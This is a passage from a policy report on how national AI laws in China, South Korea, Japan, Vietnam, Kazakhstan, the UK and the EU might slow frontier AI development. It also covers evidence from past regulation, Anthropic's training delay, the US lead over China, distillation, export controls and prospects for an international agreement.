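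Whether a company needs a license depends largely on where its model runs. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through a website, an app or a paid interface would not. According to Xie and Huang, companies would get automatic licenses to publish restricted technology as open source, to run their own computing centers abroad or to do joint research there. Technology that is already public would be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

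Registration seems to be quick, at least for well-known companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, six days after the rule took effect, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

The controls could delay selling technology to a foreign buyer or installing a model in another country. They would not restrict training in China or affect distillation of American models, which brings capabilities into the country rather than sending them out. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control, but the draft mainly restricts foreign access to the technology.

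### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer to regulating frontier development. The National Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Most of its duties concern products. For example, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring.

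The Act also has a compute threshold, which an enforcement decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in California and ten times the EU's figure. The decree adds other conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all of them.

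A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the government. These duties could apply to work done before release. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act names no catastrophic risks, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, so it gives companies less guidance than the EU's Code of Practice on which dangers to test for.

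The maximum fine, 30 million won or about $20,000, is tiny by the standards of the industry. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion takes in that much in roughly nine seconds. If a company neglects its safety duties, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. An order to stop could matter much more than the fine, but nobody knows whether a minister would issue one against a major developer.

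The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Sim (2026) reported for the Korean news agency Newspim that Amazon Web Services had praised this focus on guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries. Praise from a company that the law regulates suggests that the first year was not very burdensome, but it is weak evidence that the approach improves safety.

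Six months after the law took effect, other companies were still complaining that the criteria for high-impact systems were unclear, according to the Korean newspaper *Edaily* (2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 did more to promote AI than to restrain it, because they direct public bodies to give AI products priority consideration. The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December, South Korea's *Electronic Times* (2026) reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked the government to extend it because the detailed standards were still not final. Small companies and startups also said they weren't ready.

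### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect by September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and wider use of AI. The Act set up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. The government must also study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and can respond with guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fine for refusing and gives officials no power to block a model.

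Schwab and colleagues found that Japan had rules or guidance on general-purpose AI in all four areas they studied, but none of it was hard law. Although Japan, like South Korea, has an AI statute, a developer that does nothing in response is in about the same position as one in a country without such a statute.

Japanese companies may still feel bound by government guidance. An anonymous Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, in which officials issued guidance that named no company, but everyone knew which one they meant. This is one person's view, and American developers may not respond to a Japanese ministry in the same way.

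The government can also influence developers as a customer. Guidelines from 2026 require it to check generative AI products against set requirements before using them, and again after a major update to the model. Developers have to pass these checks to win government contracts, but can ignore them if they sell only to private customers. The checks may affect which products the government buys, but they are unlikely to slow the training of frontier models in the United States.

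### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. Like the product rules in the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk. A provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, and a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements) before anyone uses it. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, but those in health care, education and finance have until September 2027.

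Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. It classifies systems by risk, requires labels on AI-generated material, and bans uses such as manipulating people without their knowledge and scoring them on their social behavior.

Both laws can delay a product, especially in Vietnam, but they have little influence over frontier training because neither country hosts a frontier developer.

### Britain's missing bill

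In July 2024 the United Kingdom's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not legislated. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports that the planned bill would make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, into a body at arm's length from ministers.

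Such a bill could have gone further than many other countries' laws. If Parliament had made the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks binding, the law could have covered training as well as release. The Tony Blair Institute warned that some commitments would be hard to turn into law. It advised the government not to write the existing promises directly into a statute, and to let expert bodies set technical details such as thresholds and testing methods. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to remain a technical body, because companies might trust it less if it became a regulator.

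In June 2025, UK ministers postponed the bill in favor of a broader one. Schwab and colleagues found that the AI Security Institute still had no statutory mandate at the end of July 2026. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, but only when companies choose to submit them. If it finds a serious problem, it cannot make the company fix the model or delay its release.

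### How common binding rules are

Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched official texts in their twenty jurisdictions and found 101 relevant instruments, from statutes to national strategies. They recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, along with who had the duty and whether it was binding. When a full search turned up nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

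Only the EU and South Korea had binding risk-assessment duties that were in force, applied across the economy and covered model developers. Australia and Brazil also had binding rules on risk assessment, but these applied to other parties, such as internet services and the courts. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted laws with compulsory assessments but had not passed them. Chile's bill had been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

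Binding rules on testing were just as rare, with only six of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI appearing in binding law. Ninety of the 136 relied at least partly on developers or users assessing themselves, and most did not state what result would count as a failure. A company can satisfy a rule like that by running a test, even if the result is alarming, so the rule gives officials little basis for delaying a release.

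The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but a later section counts Article 30 of the South Korean Act as such a duty. The article's wording may explain the conflict, because it requires companies only to make an effort to have high-impact systems verified or certified in advance.

The twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample, and the researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains why the EU's coverage looks so complete. They also studied what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them, which could make Japan look less strict than it is and South Korea look stricter than it is. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and China, which hosts frontier developers, were not in the sample.

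### The laws compared

| Country | Instrument | When duties begin | Strongest sanction | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures, 2023 | Before public release | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Can delay release, but leaves training for internal use alone |
| China | Labelling rules, 2025 | When a service generates or spreads content | Penalties under other laws | Negligible |
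| China | Draft export controls, 2026 | Before a transfer abroad | Fines or prosecution under trade and criminal law | Can delay transfers abroad, but not training in China |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | For frontier safety, once a system passes 10²⁶ FLOP and meets the other conditions | Order to stop a violation, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Small |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | A general duty to cooperate, with no trigger | None | None directly, and the Act aims to speed up AI |
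| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force 2026 | Before a system goes on the market | Administrative penalties or prosecution | Can delay high-risk products |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force 2026 | Mostly when someone offers or uses a system | Administrative penalties | Negligible for frontier models |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No legal duty to submit models for testing | None | None, unless companies act on test results voluntarily |

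## Whether laws slow technical development

None of the AI laws now in force limits how fast a company may train models, so most of the evidence on whether laws can slow a technology comes from other fields. Economists have measured innovation before and after new rules on medicines, personal data and employment. A law can reduce innovation, push inventors toward other kinds of work, or lead them to work or launch their products elsewhere. It can also delay only the release of products that already exist. Such a delay affects customers but may not slow development, because a developer that launches a model six months late in Europe may have spent those months training the next one.

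### New drugs after 1962

The best-known study examines American drug regulation. Before 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to block a new drug whose maker had not shown that it was safe. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on patients. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

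To see how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies wanted more new drugs when the market was growing. He judged that growth from prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80 percent of the variation, and projected it forward. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

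Peltzman checked his estimate against Britain, which had not passed the same law. In 1960 and 1961, companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain. From 1966 to 1971 they introduced only 0.52 times as many, a relative fall of 54 percent. His model gives a fall of 66 percent for the same years. He thought the British figures understated the effect, because British firms that also sold in America might abandon a drug too expensive to test to American standards.

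The projection rests on only 15 yearly observations from an erratic period. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, although the model accounts for almost all of that drop. M. Dale Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug companies, found that the amendments had no observable effect on the existing decline in new products between 1963 and 1967. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a new product. In Peltzman's data, combinations and copies of existing drugs fell from 351.5 a year in 1955–58 to 239.3 in 1959–62, before the law, while drugs with new formulas did not, so a count of all new products would show an earlier decline.

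Britain had a smaller decline than the United States, which counts against the other explanation, that chemists had run out of easy discoveries. This comparison is harder to dismiss than the projection. But it does not show that companies invented fewer drugs, because Peltzman counted the drugs they introduced in America, and some of the missing drugs may have been on sale abroad. His study is therefore strong evidence that the law reduced the supply of new drugs to Americans, but weaker evidence that it slowed discovery.

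Whether the law did more good than harm is a separate dispute. Leaving safety out of the calculation, Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy specialists gave to attempts to settle the matter. Lighter regulation may not always encourage invention. A later reassessment, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that easing the rules on generic drugs discouraged innovation, though consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost.

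Drug companies also had more reason than AI developers to slow down. The FDA could stop or change their clinical trials, and the companies earned nothing from a drug until the agency approved it. But an AI company can benefit from a model before releasing it, by using it to help build the next one.

### European apps and French employers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They estimated, using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to launch them, that the law would eventually reduce the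 benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so losing half of the new ones also means losing some that would have succeeded.

This is evidence of less innovation, not just later access. But the GDPR applied to any app that served Europeans, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison. They relied heavily on the timing, and other changes in the app market could account for some of the fall. Many app developers are also tiny, and legal costs that make a hobbyist give up would hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

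In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French firms, which take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees. They compared the patents of firms just below that size with those of smaller and larger firms. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold. These firms also responded less when demand for their exports grew, apparently because hiring more people would have brought the extra duties. The researchers estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5 percent.

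The French rules also led firms near the threshold to produce fewer minor improvements, but had little effect on radical inventions. For a firm with 49 employees, a small improvement might bring in just enough business to push it over the threshold, while a breakthrough would make it so much larger that the cost of the duties would hardly matter. The estimate for the whole economy depends on the study's model, and the rules governed employment, not research. Still, frontier developers are far above any such threshold and are aiming for breakthroughs, so ordinary compliance costs would probably slow them less than they slow small firms.

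### A pause on virus research

In October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began reviewing such proposals one at a time. By early 2019, they had allowed two influenza projects to resume, more than four years after the pause began.

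The delay to those projects is documented and does not depend on a statistical model. The total effect on the field is harder to measure because nobody knows how many experiments scientists never proposed. The pause applied only to federal funding, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could do similar work. The list of affected projects does not show whether any research moved to those laboratories.

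The funding pause is the closest of these cases to a halt in AI training because it stopped the research itself. Officials could identify a small number of projects and withhold the money they depended on. AI companies do not need federal grants, so a government that wanted the same result would have to restrict their computing power or how they use it.

### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited months for some AI products, and companies have often blamed European law. The table gives four well-documented cases.

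| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law that contributed to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law, after Ireland's regulator asked for more information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law, after the same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
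| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | Withheld from EU users at launch | Meta cited unpredictable regulation in general |

The AI Act was not the main legal obstacle to the first three products. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all three were already available in the EU. Companies may also have had commercial reasons for launching in stages, and a company lobbying against a law has an interest in blaming it for delays.

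These cases are much better evidence of delayed access than of slower development, because Google and Meta kept building better models while their products were unavailable in the EU. While Bard was unavailable there, Google moved the chatbot to a stronger model, PaLM 2, and announced that it was already training Gemini. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, eight months before its assistant reached the EU.

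### Training schedules under the new AI laws

There is little sign so far that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has changed when leading companies train or release their models. The best-documented changes of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standards. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures, including its training delay, as voluntary and unilateral.

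The prospect of a law may have influenced Anthropic. Amodei presents the measures as demonstrating the principles he wants Congress to adopt, so the company may have acted partly to make legislation more likely. That would be an effect of lawmaking, though not of any statute now in force.

Progress also sped up after companies' duties under the two laws began. METR found this at Anthropic, and Larsen and colleagues see a "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's training results over the past year or so. Progress might have been even faster without the laws, but if they slowed these companies at all, other factors more than offset the slowdown.

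A law that made companies spend much more on safety might not slow them either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, increasing safety research delays new capabilities if the extra computing power comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers.

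In Gan's main example, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves and how much service customers can give up. If those assumptions hold, a law could make AI safer without slowing it, and a study that measured only the pace of development might wrongly conclude that the law had failed.

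### Why a six-week delay might gain only a few days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

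Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while the AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland explains that the estimate assumes Anthropic's other research and development continues. During the delay, researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the models they already have.

Improvements made during the delay also go into the postponed run. Forecasters often express this as effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra used the idea in a 2020 forecast. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a six-week delay would give a run of the same size about 13 percent more effective compute. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026)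 calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and would therefore restrict the internal use of new models instead of delaying training.

What the company does lose is the new model's help with research for six weeks. A simplified calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's own, shows how small that loss could be. If the delay lasts w days, and research with the older model goes at a fraction r of the speed that the new model would allow, the lost progress is w × (1 − r). For a 42-day delay:

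| Speed of research without the new model (r) | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| 94% | 2.5 days |
| 80% | 8.4 days |
| 50% | 21 days |
| 0% (all research stops) | 42 days |

An estimate of two to three days makes sense if the next model would speed up research by only about 5 to 8 percent. If the model would double the speed of research, the same delay would gain three weeks.

The real delay may be longer than estimated. Lifland says the group's modeling probably underestimates it slightly. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the work that the estimate assumes will continue. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could also extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its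 progress by January.

Delaying the use of each new model in research should gain more time than delaying one training run. Lifland estimates that a company keeping to Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more.

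Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model as Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Their results are broadly consistent with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because any error in the shared model would affect both.

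By the same reasoning, a law that postponed training runs but did not restrict research would gain little time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed limit on research computing power, by contrast, might gain a year.

### How to tell whether a law had slowed the frontier

One sign that a law had slowed technical development would be slower progress in the best internal models at the companies it covered, starting soon after it took effect, with no similar slowdown at comparable companies it did not cover. A fall in new releases would not be enough, since companies could keep improving models that they used only internally. Audited records of computing power could show whether the companies had cut back their research. Without such records, the effects of a chip shortage or a failed training run might be mistaken for the effect of the law.

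In a hypothetical example, companies covered by a law had been gaining 20 points a year on a capability index, and similar companies elsewhere had been gaining 16. After the law takes effect, the covered companies gain 12 points a year and the others gain 15. The others' growth fell by one point without the law, so the covered companies' growth would probably have fallen to about 19 without it. They gain 12 instead, so the law slowed their development by roughly 37 percent.

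This method could underestimate the effect of an American law. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. If the law slowed the comparison group too, subtracting that group's slowdown would remove part of the law's effect from the estimate.

Whether a law slows development also depends on what it measures. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed to limit pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both published for their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers it useful for research and for forecasting a model's strength. But if a law slowed improvement in pretraining loss, companies could make up the difference in later training, when models learn to solve scientific problems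 and write code.

The AI Futures Project would instead have auditors see the test results of internal models and combine them into a single index. Ideally the index would include private tests, which companies would find harder to train for. Even with a good index, a law that slowed development by a fifth could go undetected for a long time if the uncertainty were as wide as in METR's estimate for Anthropic.

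## Whether one country can slow down alone

A law that slows American companies does not bind Chinese ones. Opponents of speed limits say such a law would give China the lead in AI or drive the work abroad. Some supporters of pacing accept part of this. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. How long a slowdown could last depends on how far ahead American companies are and how fast Chinese companies could advance without them.

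### Estimates of the American lead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in AI by about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted development, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Most outside tests give a similar lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)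 matched the Chinese model, released in June, with an American one from six months earlier. In hacking ability, the lag was only four months.

Others think the American lead has nearly gone. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap in performance had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the best American ones at front-end coding, which prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

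A small gap in scores can represent months of work. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than 3 percent below the 160 of Anthropic's Fable 5. Yet American models had reached Kimi K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. On another index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks, the same method showed a lag of about a month and a half. These comparisons may understate the American lead, since American companies have stronger models they have not released.

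These estimates also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For a slowdown, how long China would need to reach the current American level matters more. scaling01 extended recent trends and calculated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after its release in April 2026. But those trends include American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those companies get through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

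### How long a lead would last

*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Suppose the lead is six months, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and a law then halves the leader's speed. If the rival keeps its pace, it gains half a month on the leader every month and catches up in 12 months. If the rival slows to three quarters of its old speed because it depends on the leader's models, it gains a quarter of a month every month and catches up in 24 months.

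In general, the lead lasts for its length in months divided by the difference between the two speeds:

| Rival's speed, compared with before | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 60% | 60 months | 10 months |
| 50% | The rival never catches up | 12 months |

The result depends mostly on the rival's speed. If the lead were eight months instead of six, the 12 months in the first row would become 16. If the rival slowed by a quarter, they would become 24. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies an even larger effect, because if China needed a year to make up six months on a stationary America, it would be advancing at half its present speed.

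If a rival keeps up its pace, the leading country cannot delay dangerous capabilities by more than the length of its lead without falling behind, however much it slows down. With a six-month lead, for example, it could work at half speed for 12 months before the rival caught up. It would still make six months' progress in that time, so dangerous capabilities would arrive only six months late.

The example assumes steady progress, but progress may not be steady if AI does more and more of the research. It also assumes the leader is willing to use up its whole lead. The AI Futures Project expects the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. American companies would then be racing while working with the most dangerous models yet, and they would have little of their lead left to use for safety.

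The value of a lead in AI is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

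### Distillation and theft

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attacks to Chinese companies, as scaling01 notes. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models.

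The documents are good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, but they do not show how much it helps. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also blames unauthorized distillation for its rivals' rapid progress. Anthropic, however, has a commercial interest in stopping those rivals.

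Test scores are inconclusive. scaling01 found that leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on one index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but it may also be easier to follow a leader than to make the advances first, and developers can train for well-known tests.

Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is further, though thin, evidence that Chinese companies are weaker on their own than their overall scores suggest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason.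 American companies block many hacking requests, so their models may give Chinese developers fewer answers of this kind to copy. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may just have put less effort into hacking.

Theft could end the lead much faster. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would have that model at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so racing to superhuman AI might give it to China almost immediately. Companies that slowed down and used the time to improve security might end up with a larger effective lead.

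Slower American progress currently slows Chinese developers too, because it gives them less to copy. Better defenses against distillation and theft would weaken this effect. If American companies blocked both completely, China would fall further behind, but a later American slowdown would no longer reduce its speed. A government therefore could not count on both the full lead from better defenses and the full effect of an American slowdown on China.

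### Export controls

Export controls can slow a rival by limiting the chips it can buy or rent. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies lacked the computing power of their American competitors, partly because of these controls. The companies had responded by making their models more efficient, and China was trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. The controls may therefore become less effective.

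Two newer restrictions, American limits on the use of overseas data centers and stronger defenses against distillation, seem to be slowing Chinese developers. They have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

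If longer intervals between releases halve the pace of Chinese progress, American companies could halve their own speed without losing ground. But each release might also be a bigger improvement, so progress could slow less than releases do. Because the two restrictions arrived at about the same time, it is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of chips and how much from a shortage of American output.

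Amodei wants export controls and pacing together. In the 2025 interview, he imagined that American companies might be two years ahead and could spend six months of that lead on safety. The same share of a six-month lead would be only about six weeks. Anthropic (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could help democracies secure "a commanding lead by 2028". Amodei and Mowshowitz both support three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. A larger lead would give companies more time for safety work, but without a law on pacing, they could keep racing each other instead.

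### Moving the work to another country

Companies could also respond to a strict law by moving research or training to a country with looser rules. For the United States, this is a smaller danger than competition from China. scaling01 notes that most AI computing power is in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. A company leaving the United States would have to find chips, electricity and data centers elsewhere, and persuade researchers to move too. A one-year limit might end before the benefits of moving outweighed the expense.

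Congress could also write the law to cover American companies' work abroad. The US government already has some control over where advanced chips go. In 2023, it began requiring export licenses for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, which has the money and ambition to host large data centers. Relocation becomes a more serious problem if limits last many years, because other countries then have time to build their own industry.

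An American state would find it harder than a country to slow AI development alone, because companies can train models in Texas while their researchers stay in California. A limit on chips located in California would therefore achieve little. The state would have to regulate companies on the basis that they have staff or customers there, and courts might object if it tried to control work done entirely elsewhere.

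### What the EU can demand

The EU has fewer chips and frontier developers, but foreign companies want its customers. EU rules spread to other countries when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make separate products, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." Safety evaluations fit this pattern well because a company that has tested a model for Europe does not need to repeat the work for customers in Brazil.

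A speed limit would be harder to impose. The EU could refuse to admit models from companies that had not observed a waiting period, wherever they did their research. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would probably accept testing that costs 1 percent of its worldwide revenue. But if waiting would let rivals take 30 percent of its worldwide revenue, the company would do better to leave Europe. It would lose less by waiting if its main rivals wanted European customers and had to wait too. The EU's influence therefore depends on how many leading companies would rather slow down than leave.

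In past disputes, companies have both complied and withdrawn. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator, then restored it with clearer privacy information and an age check. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 because of a law that made it pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed. OpenAI could satisfy the regulator with modest changes, while Google objected to the basic terms of the law. AI developers also sometimes prefer to stay away, as Meta did when it kept some of its Llama models out of Europe. This denies Europeans access to the models but does not slow frontier AI development.

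### From domestic law to an international agreement

According to the AI Futures Project, domestic limits could gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades because the rival would also slow down. But under such an agreement, countries might build up large stocks of chips that they could not use for training. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of them at once.

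An agreement also looks difficult to reach. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported that expectations of a serious agreement were low and that both sides were deeply suspicious. In November, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it does not limit either country's research.

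Supporters of domestic law think it can help prepare for an international agreement, because auditors would learn to check what companies do with their chips and officials would learn to measure the capabilities of unreleased models. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. The AI Futures Project adds that China might copy American rules because it also wants AI development to be safe.

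Only some of this experience would carry over to international inspections. If an American company lies to its auditors, the auditors can turn to courts and whistleblowers. International inspectors might face a government that hides chips, tampers with equipment and silences witnesses. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to develop monitoring hardware now, such as devices that check the traffic between chips. It warns that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to convince the other that it is complying. The chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could help inspectors find undeclared data centers.

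A domestic law could also respond to what China does. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening the American limit if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. This would give Beijing a reason to slow down, which an unconditional limit would not. But American officials would need to know how fast China was advancing, and analysts could not agree on that even when they were assessing Kimi K3, a model that anyone could test.

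## Whether lawmaking can keep up with AI

Laws usually take years to write and pass, and a technology can change a great deal in that time. Gary Marchant calls this lag the "pacing problem" and bases his case for soft law partly on it. The term does not refer to deliberately slowing AI.

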